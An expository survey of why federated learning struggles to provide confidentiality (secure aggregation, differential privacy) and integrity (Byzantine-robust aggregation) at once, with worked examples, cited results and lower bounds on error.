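# Why it is harder to guarantee integrity and confidentiality together than separately in distributed learning

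## Distributed learning and its two guarantees

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each holder computes on its own data and sends the result, a long list of numbers, to a server, which combines the lists to improve the model. These numbers can reveal the data they were computed from, even though the raw data is never sent. The server also cannot verify from the numbers alone that a holder computed them honestly.

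Cryptography or added noise can hide what any one holder sent, and robust statistics can limit the harm from false contributions. These remedies are hard to combine because a statistical filter usually finds a bad contribution by comparing it with the others, and hiding the contributions is meant to prevent that comparison. Researchers have tried to get around this with carefully sized noise, zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement about hidden data is true and reveal nothing else), computation on secret pieces of data, and protected processor hardware.

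### One training round

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning, the best-known form of distributed learning, for data on mobile phones. Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server picks some of the clients, which are devices or organisations that hold training data, and sends them the current model, a vector $w$ with one entry per parameter. Each client takes a small batch of its own records, computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and moves the model in the opposite direction to improve it. The client then sends back an update, which is either a single gradient or the change in the model after many such steps.

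The server averages the updates and gives more weight to clients with more data. If client $i$ has $m_i$ records and update $g_i$, and the selected clients have $M$ records between them, the new model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{M}\, g_i .$$

(When the updates are plain gradients, a step size multiplies the sum.) The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, with perhaps 10,000 phones out of 10 million taking part in each round. A group of hospitals would have far fewer clients, all of them nearly always online. The paper also observes that the server needs only the sum of the weighted updates and the total number of records to update the model, not any individual update. Much of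 the later cryptography relies on this observation.

### What an update gives away, and what a bad one can do

A gradient is computed from training records, and when there are few of them, they can be easy to recover from it. Suppose a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of two inputs plus a constant, with squared error as the loss. A client computes the gradient on one record with inputs 3 and 5, for which the model's prediction is 0.2 too high. The gradient is 0.4 for the constant, and 1.2 and 2.0 for the two weights. Dividing each weight's gradient by the constant's gradient gives the original inputs, 3 and 5.

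Deep networks seldom allow such a neat division, so a gradient inversion attack works by search. The attacker starts from random inputs, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the one the client sent. Sometimes the attacker can skip the search. In a typical language model, some parameters have a non-zero gradient only if a particular word occurs in the input, so, as Bonawitz and colleagues note, the non-zero entries of an update reveal which words its owner recently typed. Membership inference aims only to determine whether a given record was in the training data, but if the records come from a cancer clinic, that alone may reveal a patient's diagnosis.

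A malicious client can also harm the model, because it can send any update it chooses. The simplest attack is to send an enormous vector, which moves the average wherever the attacker wants. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a few malicious clients can also do significant damage with values moderate enough to be hard to detect. Some attackers want to lower the model's accuracy. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a certain sticker in a photograph. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so its overall accuracy hardly changes and the usual tests miss the backdoor.

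### Confidentiality, integrity and the adversaries

Confidentiality guarantees that no other party learns more about a client's data than the agreed output reveals. A protocol can meet this guarantee perfectly even if the agreed output itself leaks information about that data. Integrity guarantees that misbehaving parties can shift the trained model only within a stated limit.

*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) defines close variants of both guarantees. Its version of integrity has two requirements. A malicious server must not be able to give the clients a false total without their noticing, and malicious clients must not be able to move the total far from the sum of the honest inputs, provided enough honest clients take part. Most of the conflict with confidentiality comes from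 the second requirement.

A guarantee must specify whom it protects against. In this literature, "the server" means both the machine and whoever controls it. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn about clients from what it sees. For example, a company might run its published software faithfully but still mine the logs. A malicious server may also break the protocol, for instance by inventing fake clients or lying about which clients have dropped out. Work that aims at both guarantees often assumes an honest-but-curious server and malicious clients, as *VFEFL* (2025) and *No Vandalism* (2024) do.

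The two designs make different assumptions about collusion. *No Vandalism* assumes that the server colludes with no client, though clients may collude with each other up to a threshold. *VFEFL* allows collusion but needs at least two honest clients. Any protocol that outputs a sum needs a similar condition. If the server colludes with all clients but one, it can subtract their updates from the sum to recover the remaining update, as *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) observes.

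"Byzantine" is the usual term for parties that may do anything, but papers use it in different senses. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four. In some papers a Byzantine party tries to uncover secrets, in others it corrupts the computation, in others it sends well-formed but poisoned updates, and in the strictest sense it may do all of these and also halt the protocol. A protocol that withstands "Byzantine clients" may therefore only stop them from learning other people's secrets, not from damaging the model.

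### Hiding updates in a sum

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates while hiding each individual update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard construction, whose core is simple enough to work through by hand.

Three clients hold the numbers 2, 3 and 40. Each pair privately agrees on a random number called a mask, which is 11 for clients 1 and 2, 5 for clients 1 and 3, and 8 for clients 2 and 3. Within each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask to the number it holds, and the other subtracts the mask from its own.

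- Client 1 sends 2 + 11 + 5 = 18.
- Client 2 sends 3 − 11 + 8 = 0.
- Client 3 sends 40 − 5 − 8 = 27.

The server adds 18, 0 and 27 and gets 45. This equals the sum of the unmasked values, 2 + 3 + 40, because each mask was added once and subtracted once.

Masks this small would leak information about the clients' numbers. If the server knew that each mask lay between 0 and 20, it could infer from the 27 that client 3's number was between 27 and 67. Real masks are uniformly random numbers modulo a large integer $R$, so totals wrap round to zero at $R$, as hours do on a clock. Each masked value is then equally likely to be any integer from 0 to $R-1$, whatever the client's number is, and the masked values together reveal nothing about the clients' numbers except their sum. Real updates have millions of entries, so each pair of clients agrees on a short seed and expands it into a mask for every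 entry.

Most of the protocol's complexity comes from handling phones that lose their connection. Suppose client 3 agrees on its masks and then disconnects. The server holds 18 + 0 = 18, which is the correct sum of 5 plus the uncancelled masks 5 and 8. Removing these masks requires secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. To split 7 in two modulo 101, one can draw 45 at random and make the other piece 63, since 45 + 63 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Either piece alone is equally consistent with every possible secret.

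The holders can also compute with their pieces. If a second number, 10, is split into 90 and 21, each holder can add its piece of 10 to its piece of 7. The results, 34 and 84, combine to 17, and neither holder has seen the 7 or the 10.

Bonawitz and colleagues use Shamir's secret sharing, in which any $t$ of $n$ pieces recover the secret and $t-1$ pieces reveal nothing. The secret is the value of a random polynomial at zero, and each piece is another point on the polynomial. With $t = 2$, the polynomial is a straight line, so it takes two points to determine it. Before sending any data, every client gives the other clients pieces of the key that generates its masks. When client 3 drops out, the remaining clients send their pieces to the server, which rebuilds the masks 5 and 8 and subtracts them.

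This repair can expose a client's value. If client 3 was only slow, its 27 may arrive just after the server has rebuilt the masks. The server can then add back 13 and recover client 3's value, 40. A malicious server could do this deliberately by falsely declaring client 3 lost. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private mask and shares pieces of it with the others too. For any given client, the others will release pieces of either the pairwise key or the private mask, but never both.

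The number of clients that must help with the unmasking depends on the threat model. A threshold of just over half is enough against a server acting alone. If clients may collude with the server, the threshold rises to just over two thirds, and the protocol tolerates collusion by just under a third of the clients. Defending against a malicious server also requires signed keys, so that the server cannot invent clients, and an extra round in which clients check that they all received the same list of survivors.

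Confidentiality of this kind requires fairly little extra communication. With about a thousand clients and a million 16-bit entries, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would unprotected. Dropouts are a bigger problem. In the 2017 prototype, with 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries, the server's computing time rose from under 5 seconds with no dropouts to nearly 7 minutes when 30% of clients dropped out. Each client's overhead in the 2017 protocol grows in proportion to the number of clients. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* later reduced this to a power of the logarithm of that number. The 2017 security proof covers only the confidentiality of honest clients' inputs, and the protocol does not check whether an input is sensible.

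### Limiting what the output reveals

The sum can leak too, and so can the model built from it. Malicious clients see the model in every round they join, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes, and secure aggregation does nothing about that. Differential privacy (DP) does. Take two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one unit, for now one record. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

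$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(d)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(d')\in S]+\delta .$$

The parameter $\epsilon$ caps how much more likely adding or removing the unit can make any outcome. With $\delta$ at zero, the cap is a factor of about 1.11 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and about 2.7 when $\epsilon$ is 1. The second parameter, $\delta$, is a small allowance for exceeding that cap.

The usual way to achieve this in training is to clip and then add noise. Clipping caps the length of a vector at some $C$: longer vectors shrink to length $C$ and keep their direction, so with a cap of 1 the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No single contribution can now move the sum by more than $C$. Gaussian noise on every coordinate of the sum then hides any one contribution. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) gives the standard calibration for a single step with $\epsilon$ below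 1, a standard deviation of

$$C\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the standard deviation of the noise is nearly ten times the cap. Noise of this size hides a single contribution but has little effect on the sum of ten thousand contributions that roughly agree. Privacy loss accumulates over the steps, and the same paper introduced the moments accountant, which gives a tighter bound on the total.

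Who adds the noise determines whether clients must trust the server and how noisy the total is. In central DP, clients trust the server with their updates, and it adds noise once, to the combined result. In local DP, each client adds noise before sending its update, so nobody has to trust the server. But the clients' noise adds up. For the same protection per update, the total from $n$ clients carries roughly $\sqrt{n}$ times as much noise as in the central model, or a hundred times as much with 10,000 clients. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes local DP as useful only where the signal is very strong, such as finding the most popular emojis. The guide also describes an intermediate approach that combines DP with secure computation. In one version, each client adds a small amount of noise under secure aggregation, so that the full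 amount appears only in the sum.

Privacy guarantees also differ in whether they protect one record or one client. Protecting a record hides whether a particular message or scan was in the data, while protecting a client hides everything that client contributed. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, argue for client-level protection in keyboard models, because someone may type the same sensitive phrase many times. Their method applies central DP at the client level by clipping each client's whole update, averaging the clipped updates and adding noise. On a dataset of 763,430 users, ordinary training reached 17.5% accuracy in next-word prediction. The private version matched it at $\epsilon = 4.6$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, but had to process about 5,000 users a round instead of 100, which took roughly 60 times the computation.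 So privacy alone need not reduce accuracy, given a trusted server and enough users.

With an untrusted server, theoretical work often protects one record at a time. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) requires that everything a client exchanges with the server be differentially private with respect to any one of the client's records. It uses the term local DP only when a client holds a single record. Record-level protection requires less noise from clients with plenty of data. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version in which each client averages the gradients of $b$ records before adding noise. One record can then change the average by at most $2C/b$, so the noise needed is inversely proportional to $b$.

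### Robust aggregation rules

The standard tool for integrity is a robust aggregation rule, which combines clients' updates in a way that keeps a malicious minority from controlling the result. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove that no weighted average withstands even one malicious client. Most later work instead uses rules proposed by this group or by Yin and colleagues.

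The coordinate-wise median outputs the middle of the clients' values for each entry of the update. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest for each entry, then averages the rest.

Krum treats each update as a whole and picks one that has close neighbours. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, the server scores each update by summing its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it, then selects the update with the lowest score. The score excludes more distant updates because otherwise some malicious clients could send vectors far away to shift the overall average, and an accomplice could then send exactly that average and have it selected.

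Suppose five clients send the single numbers 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 100, the last from an attacker. The honest average is 1.15.

| Rule | Result | What the server must read |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20.92 | The sum |
| Median | 1.2 | The order of the clients' values in every coordinate |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 1.23 | The same order, then the sum of the values that remain |
| Krum with $f = 1$ | 1.0 | The distance between every pair of updates, then the winning update |

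Krum keeps one update and discards the other four, honest or not, which is wasteful. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates. MultiKrum had no robustness proof until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

These rules have limits even when the server can read everything. None can work once half the clients are malicious, and Krum's proof requires $2f+2<n$. The proof also requires the honest updates to be similar enough that their standard deviation, multiplied by a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$, is less than the length of the true gradient. For five clients and one attacker, the factor is about 4.2, so the standard deviation must be less than a quarter of that length. Anything that increases it, including noise, reduces this margin.

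Some loss is unavoidable whatever the rule. Yin and colleagues show that if a fraction $\alpha$ of $n$ clients is malicious and each client holds $m$ records, then on strongly convex problems (those with a single, well-curved minimum) no method can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors. The second term is ordinary sampling error, and the first is the price of integrity alone. The trimmed mean attains this rate, so in that setting integrity without confidentiality is close to a solved problem.

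Secure aggregation provides only the guarantee in the first line of the table. In 2026, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues still considered it unclear whether the median, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum are compatible with existing secure aggregation schemes, which mostly compute weighted sums. In the example of the three masked clients, the median of the original values 2, 3 and 40 is 3, a sensible answer if the third client is lying. But the server receives the masked values 18, 0 and 27, whose median is 18, and fresh masks would give a different median.

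## What a server can and cannot check when it sees only a sum

Secure aggregation gives the server one vector per round, the sum of the clients' updates. Any defense the server uses against malicious clients has to work from that vector. Blanchard and colleagues gave a one-line proof that no choice of weights in the sum can keep every client's influence small.

### Why a sum is not enough

Suppose the server combines the updates $V_1,\dots,V_n$ with any fixed weights $\lambda_i$, none of them zero. Client $n$ is malicious and wants the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

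$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

The honest terms cancel and the server is left with $U$. If the server averages updates from three clients and the two honest clients send 2 and 3, an attacker who wants an average of 100 sends 295. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would stop this, but the server would first have to know which client is the attacker.

The proof assumes that the attacker can see the other clients' updates, which secure aggregation hides. Hiding them makes the attack somewhat less precise but has little other effect, because the attacker receives the current model every round and can use it to estimate what honest clients will send. If its estimate of their sum is off by 3, the average of three clients' updates misses the attacker's target by 1.

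Integrity therefore needs a rule that is not a weighted sum, such as the median, but a server cannot compute the median from a sum. Suppose three clients hold 15, 15 and 15 in one round and 2, 3 and 40 in another. Both rounds total 45, but the medians are 15 and 3. A server that receives only the number 45 must give the same answer both times, so it gets at least one median wrong, however much computing power it has.

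The server can still check the sum by testing the new model on its own data and discarding the round if accuracy drops, although a backdoor would often pass this test. Even when accuracy does drop, the server cannot tell which client to exclude, so the attacker can come back. If 1% of clients are malicious and each round draws 100 at random, about 63% of rounds contain at least one malicious client.

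Some designers accept the limit. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, whose protocol computes only averages, assume that clients follow it. They consider this reasonable for institutions such as hospitals, which know each other and can make agreements before training starts.

### Sums of small groups

The most direct compromise is to reveal several smaller sums. The server divides the clients into groups, runs secure aggregation inside each group, and applies a robust rule to the group averages. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo, 2021) presents a system called SHARE that does this. If each group has only one client, SHARE is ordinary robust aggregation and hides no client's update from the server, while if all clients are in one group, it is ordinary secure aggregation and cannot filter out bad updates.

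How large can the groups be? With $n$ clients in groups of size $g$, there are $n/g$ groups. One malicious client is enough to spoil its group, since it controls that group's sum. In the worst case the $f$ malicious clients all land in different groups and spoil $f$ of them. A median of the group averages needs a majority of clean groups, so $f$ must be less than half of $n/g$, which gives

$$g < \frac{n}{2f}.$$

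Velicheti and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule tolerates $q_0$ bad inputs when applied to individual clients, it tolerates only $q_0/g$ malicious clients when applied to groups of size $g$.

Random assignment corrupts fewer groups than the worst case, in which every malicious client is in a different group, because some malicious clients will share a group. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, a group of $g$ clients contains none of them with probability about $(1-f/n)^g$. On average, most groups are clean as long as this probability is more than one half.

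| Malicious share of clients | Largest group, worst case | Largest group, random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 68 |
| 5% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 4 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | 3 |

The limits for random assignment hold only on average, so they are a poor guide for small populations. Suppose 60 clients, six of them malicious, are randomly split into ten groups of six. Counting the possible assignments shows that a strict majority of the groups is clean, meaning free of malicious clients, in only 32% of draws. Exactly half are clean in another 49%. With 6,000 clients, the same share of them malicious and the same group size, a clean majority is almost certain. Splitting the 60 clients into groups of four would guarantee a clean majority, because six malicious clients can spoil at most six of the 15 groups.

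Rejecting every group that contains an attacker also discards the data of the honest clients in those groups. With 10% malicious clients and random groups of six, 41% of honest clients share a group with an attacker.

Averaging inside a group also helps the server, because it evens out the differences between honest clients, and robust rules work best when honest inputs look alike. Velicheti and colleagues tested this without an attacker, giving each client pictures from only two of ten classes. The median and Krum failed on individual updates but did better on group averages, especially when the server regrouped the same updates several times and averaged the results.

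The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and had 60 clients, 12 of which trained on wrong labels. With groups of three, training with the trimmed mean or Krum converged. With larger groups, accuracy fell and training began to diverge. When 20% of clients are malicious, a group size of three is already above the worst-case limit and just within the limit for random assignment, so the success depended on how clients happened to be assigned to groups and on an attack described in the paper as mild.

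The Zeno++ rule worked at every group size in that test. It compares each group's average with a gradient that the server computes on its own data, so it does not need most groups to be free of malicious clients. In the experiments, the server's data was a balanced sample of 5% of the clients' training data. Assuming the server has such a sample is a strong assumption for a system meant to keep that data from it.

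### What small groups reveal

In a group of four, the server learns the sum of the four members' updates. If the model is for a phone keyboard, the server may learn that at least one of four people typed a particular word, whereas full secure aggregation would have shown only that at least one of a thousand did. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) notes that attacks which infer training data from updates lose much of their power once a sum covers more than about 100 participants. Every limit in the table above is below that. Collusion is also easier in a small group, since three members of a group of four can expose the fourth.

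Forming new groups each round makes this worse, because the server can combine sums that are each perfectly secure on their own to work out one client's value. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold 2, 3 and 40, and their values stay the same for three rounds. The server receives a sum of 5 for clients 1 and 2, then 43 for clients 2 and 3, then 42 for clients 1 and 3. It can add 5 and 42 and subtract 43 to get 4, which is twice client 1's value.

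*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) uses this pattern of pairs to show that guarantees for one round do not carry over to many. It also proves that if the server picks a fixed fraction of the $N$ clients at random each round, and the local models do not change between rounds, then $N$ rounds are enough to recover every individual model, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as $N$ grows. This result assumes the server sees one sum per round. A grouped design releases $n/g$ sums per round, so the server could have enough equations after little more than $g$ regroupings.

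SHARE is an extreme case because it can regroup the same updates several times within one round. Its experiments used ten regroupings by default. With 60 clients in groups of three, the server would see 200 sums involving only 60 unknown updates, almost certainly enough to solve for every update. Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge that regrouping creates an extra vulnerability and report that a single grouping often worked well.

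Real updates change between rounds, which makes the equations inexact. They change little near the end of training, and a server that can freeze the model can keep them nearly constant. Lam and colleagues assumed a server that could do this, which gives it more power than an honest-but-curious server has. They recovered individual updates from repeated sums with up to thousands of participants, treating the remaining variation as noise. Their server was not given the list of participants in each round, so it inferred the list from routine device statistics, such as how often each phone had trained over the past ten rounds. A server that assigns the groups itself does not need this step.

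The remedy proposed by So and colleagues is to keep clients in fixed batches that always take part together or not at all. With eight clients in four pairs, the server may pick any two pairs each round, and no combination of sums over any number of rounds will separate the members of a pair. They prove that any scheme with this guarantee must have such batches, provided each round selects at most half the clients. Batching can reduce participation, because one offline phone excludes its whole batch. In simulations with 120 clients and a target of 12 per round, batches of three or four kept almost as many participants as random selection did. Batches of 12 gave the best confidentiality but the lowest test accuracy.

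Fixed groups are bad for integrity, though, because an honest client that stays grouped with an attacker may never get its data into the model. Regrouping is the natural way to spread that loss among clients, so the two guarantees conflict over how often to change the groups as well as how large to make them.

### Finding malicious clients with overlapping groups

A server that applies a robust rule to separate groups can reject a bad group but cannot tell which member made it bad. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adapting group testing, a method for finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples. Each client belongs to one or more overlapping groups, and the pattern of bad groups indicates which clients are responsible.

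One example in FedGT has five clients and two groups, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 5}. If only the first group fails its test, clients 2, 3 and 5 are cleared and the suspect is client 1 or client 4. If both groups fail, the simplest explanation is that client 2, the only member of both groups, is malicious. Since tests can be wrong, FedGT uses all the results to calculate how likely each client is to be malicious, assuming that 5% of tests give the wrong answer. The server then drops the suspects and runs ordinary secure aggregation with the remaining clients.

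The server holds 100 labelled examples and scores each group's combined model on them. It then clusters the groups by this score and by a one-number summary of the model's weights, and declares the best-scoring cluster clean.

Overlap between groups also weakens privacy, because the server can subtract one group's sum from another's. If the groups were {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3}, the difference would be client 1's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that their scheme is as private as secure aggregation with $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients that appear in any combination of the group sums. They use the theory of error-correcting codes to choose groupings that keep $r$ high. For example, $r$ is 4 with 15 clients in eight groups of four, and 6 with 30 clients in 12 groups of six.

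This measure counts clients but ignores how heavily each one weighs in the combination. Such a measure is weak, according to So and colleagues, because a combination of two clients' updates would count as two even if it consisted almost entirely of one of them. The proof also covers only the group sums. In the five-client example, suppose the server drops client 1 and then sums the other four clients' updates before they have changed much. It can subtract the sum for {2, 3, 5} to isolate client 4's update.

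In the experiments, the malicious clients trained on falsified data, and the server ran the group test only once. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 when five of the 15 clients labelled horses as deer. RFA is an earlier defence that uses several secure sums per round to approximate a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. One version of FedGT removes every client whose level of suspicion is above a threshold, and the other first estimates the number of attackers and then removes that many clients.

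| Defence | Horses classified as deer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% |
| RFA | 25.2% | 79.7% |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6% | 79.5% |
| FedGT, threshold | 5.3% | 76.5% |
| Server knows the attackers | 3.7% | 80.5% |

The threshold version nearly eliminated the attack, but it also removed so many honest clients that overall accuracy fell below what the model reached with no defence. When the attackers instead scrambled all the labels to ruin the model, RFA did slightly better than either version of FedGT, with 78.5% accuracy against 76.8% for the threshold version.

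False alarms were worse on a medical dataset of skin lesions, where the clients' data varied widely. With five attackers who labelled melanomas as moles, accuracy averaged over the classes was 54.9% with the threshold version and 60.3% with no defence. A clinic with unusual patients can look much like an attacker, and the server cannot examine the clinic's update to tell the difference.

The grouping for 15 clients also has a limit of about five attackers. With more than that, the chance that every group contains an attacker exceeds 20%, and when every group fails the test, the server flags every client. An attacker could also behave well until the single test is over. Testing in every round would deal with that but would require more communication.

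### Two recent grouped designs

*CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) also uses small groups, but because of the limits of quantum hardware. In quantum secure aggregation, clients share an entangled state and hold one qubit each. Each client rotates its qubit by an angle proportional to the number it contributes. The rotations add up in the joint state, so the server can measure their total without seeing any single one. Such states decay roughly exponentially as the number of qubits grows, so CQSA uses clusters of four or five clients and applies a robust rule to the cluster totals. By the worst-case count above, clusters of five can work only if fewer than 10% of clients are malicious.

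The simulations of CQSA measure only how well the entangled states survive noise, which they do better in small clusters. Nath and Kasyap did not simulate training under attack. They argue that existing robust rules will still work because the encoding preserves the distances and angles between vectors. The encoding does preserve these, but that does not determine how many clusters will be clean. They also count reshuffling the clusters each round as a protection for privacy, because no fixed set of clients is exposed repeatedly, but the results of So and colleagues suggest that reshuffling weakens privacy.

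*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) splits trust between two servers that must not collude. Each client sends its update plus random noise to one server, and its update minus the same noise to the other. The design fixes a flaw in an earlier system, LSFL, in which one server sent the other a measure of how far each client's share was from the overall average. If a single client revealed its share to the receiving server, that server could work out the average, and from it every other client's update.

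DSFL sends sums for overlapping groups instead. With ten clients, of which 20% are expected to be malicious, it uses one group of everyone and six groups of three. A server measures how far each group's average is from the overall average, then scores each client by adding up the distances for the groups it belongs to. The system keeps the eight clients whose scores are closest to the median. Clients that are repeatedly rejected run out of credits and have to leave.

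Herath and colleagues argue that the servers cannot recover individual updates because there are fewer sums than clients, so the equations have no unique solution. But the sums can still reveal a lot about the updates. In their example grouping, two groups of three clients share two members, so subtracting one group's sum from the other's gives the exact difference between the updates of the two clients they don't share.

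DSFL's reported accuracy is high, but the comparisons need care. The abstract contrasts its 97.15% on CIFAR-10 with 9.39% for plain averaging, but the second figure comes from CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, with a different share of attackers. In the same setting as DSFL's 97.15%, with 20% of clients malicious and data spread evenly across clients, plain averaging reaches 52.56% and LSFL reaches 97.53%, slightly more than DSFL. On CIFAR-100 with unevenly spread data, DSFL reaches 61.18% and LSFL 59.60%. Some of the baseline results look odd. Plain averaging on that version of CIFAR-100 does worse with 10% attackers (9.39%) than with 20% (28.10%), and DSFL under attack beats plain averaging with no attack. The evidence for DSFL's speed is clearer, with a round taking 55.9 milliseconds, compared with 22.4 for plain averaging and about a second for a system based on encryption.

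### Two ways past the limit

The argument at the start of this section assumes that the server learns only a sum and that clients may send anything, but a protocol can drop either assumption.

A protocol that drops the first assumption computes more than one sum. Cryptography can in principle evaluate any function of hidden inputs, including a median, so the obstacle is overhead. Some protocols reveal the distances between updates so that the server can run Krum, but Xhemrishi and colleagues point out that it is unclear what else those distances leak. RFA uses only repeated sums, but Velicheti and colleagues observe that it relies on malicious clients following its steps over several exchanges.

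Dropping the second assumption means keeping the sum but restricting the updates that go into it. If every update must have length at most $C$, replacing one honest update with a malicious one moves the average of $n$ clients by at most $2C/n$. With 1,000 clients, that is 0.2% of $C$. The server still sees only the sum, so it needs some way to verify that each update is within the limit.

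## Lower bounds on error when clients add privacy noise

Under local DP, unlike secure aggregation, the server receives each client's noisy update separately, so it can apply the median, Krum or any other robust rule. But the noise spreads out the honest updates, which makes a malicious one harder to detect.

In a large model, privacy noise pushes honest updates far apart. Suppose a model has a million parameters, the true gradient has length 1, and every honest client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each entry. A client needs this much noise to get $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for a single round if it clips each record's gradient to length 1 and averages about 1,900 records. The squares of the noise entries add up over a million parameters, so the noise vector has length 10 and two honest updates lie about 14.1 apart.

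A malicious client can skip the noise and send a vector of length 5 that points in exactly the wrong direction. The vector's distance from each honest update is $\sqrt{10^2+6^2}$, or about 11.7. This is less than the distance between honest updates, so Krum would select the malicious vector.

### The 2021 incompatibility result

Guerraoui and colleagues were the first to analyse this problem theoretically, in 2021. They started from the standard test for a robust rule, a general form of the limit on spread in Krum's proof. If $V$ is the variance of an honest client's gradient before it adds noise, and $\nabla$ is the true gradient, the rule passes when

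$$\frac{\sqrt{V}}{\|\nabla\|} \le k(n,f).$$

The limit $k(n,f)$ depends on the rule, the number of clients $n$ and the number of malicious clients $f$. A rule that passes this variance-to-norm test is Byzantine resilient. Its output stays bounded in size and, on average, points within an acute angle of the true gradient, so training converges.

Privacy noise adds its own variance to the numerator. With $d$ parameters, batches of $b$ records and gradients clipped at length $C$, the test becomes

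$$\frac{\sqrt{V + \dfrac{8\,d\,C^2\ln(1.25/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 b^2}}}{\|\nabla\|} \le k(n,f).$$

The factor $d$ appears because the client adds noise to each of the $d$ entries. Clipping limits the denominator to $C$, so the left side grows with model size because the gradient cannot grow enough to offset the added noise. Only weaker privacy, fewer malicious clients or larger batches can counter this growth.

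How large the batches must be depends on the rule. For Krum and the median, Guerraoui and colleagues show that $b$ must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{nd}$. The most tolerant rule they considered is minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which finds the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together and averages them. Its limit is $(n-f)/(\sqrt{8}f)$, and putting this into the test shows that the malicious share of clients can be at most of the order of

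$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{d}+b}.$$

Tolerating a fixed share of malicious clients therefore requires $b$ to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Guerraoui and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, for which $\sqrt{d}$ is about 5,060. They conclude that each client would need batches of more than 5,000 records, which they call clearly impractical.

That figure leaves out the constants, which make the requirement stricter. With 10% malicious clients, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the full inequality requires batches of about 31,000 records, even if the gradient is as long as clipping allows and honest clients differ only in their noise. With batches of 100, the inequality would allow about one malicious client in 2,800.

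Guerraoui and colleagues also prove a result for strongly convex problems that covers every Byzantine-resilient rule, including ones nobody has invented. After $T$ rounds, the error can be as large as the order of

$$\frac{d\,\ln(1/\delta)}{T\,b^2\epsilon^2},$$

whereas without noise the error has no factor $d$. But this comparison changes only the noise and leaves the attackers as they were. The proof even uses an imaginary rule that always outputs an honest client's noisy gradient, so attackers have no influence at all. It shows that noise is expensive in large models, which is also true when every client is honest. It does not show that malicious clients raise the price.

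### Why failing the test does not settle the matter

Passing the variance-to-norm test is sufficient for Byzantine resilience, but a rule that fails the test may still be resilient, as Guerraoui and colleagues acknowledged in the 2021 paper. They used the test because nobody had another way to check a rule in theory. Byzantine resilience is also sufficient but not necessary for successful training, and Allouah and colleagues later objected that it is too restrictive. This method of proof requires the batch sizes above, but a different proof might work with smaller ones.

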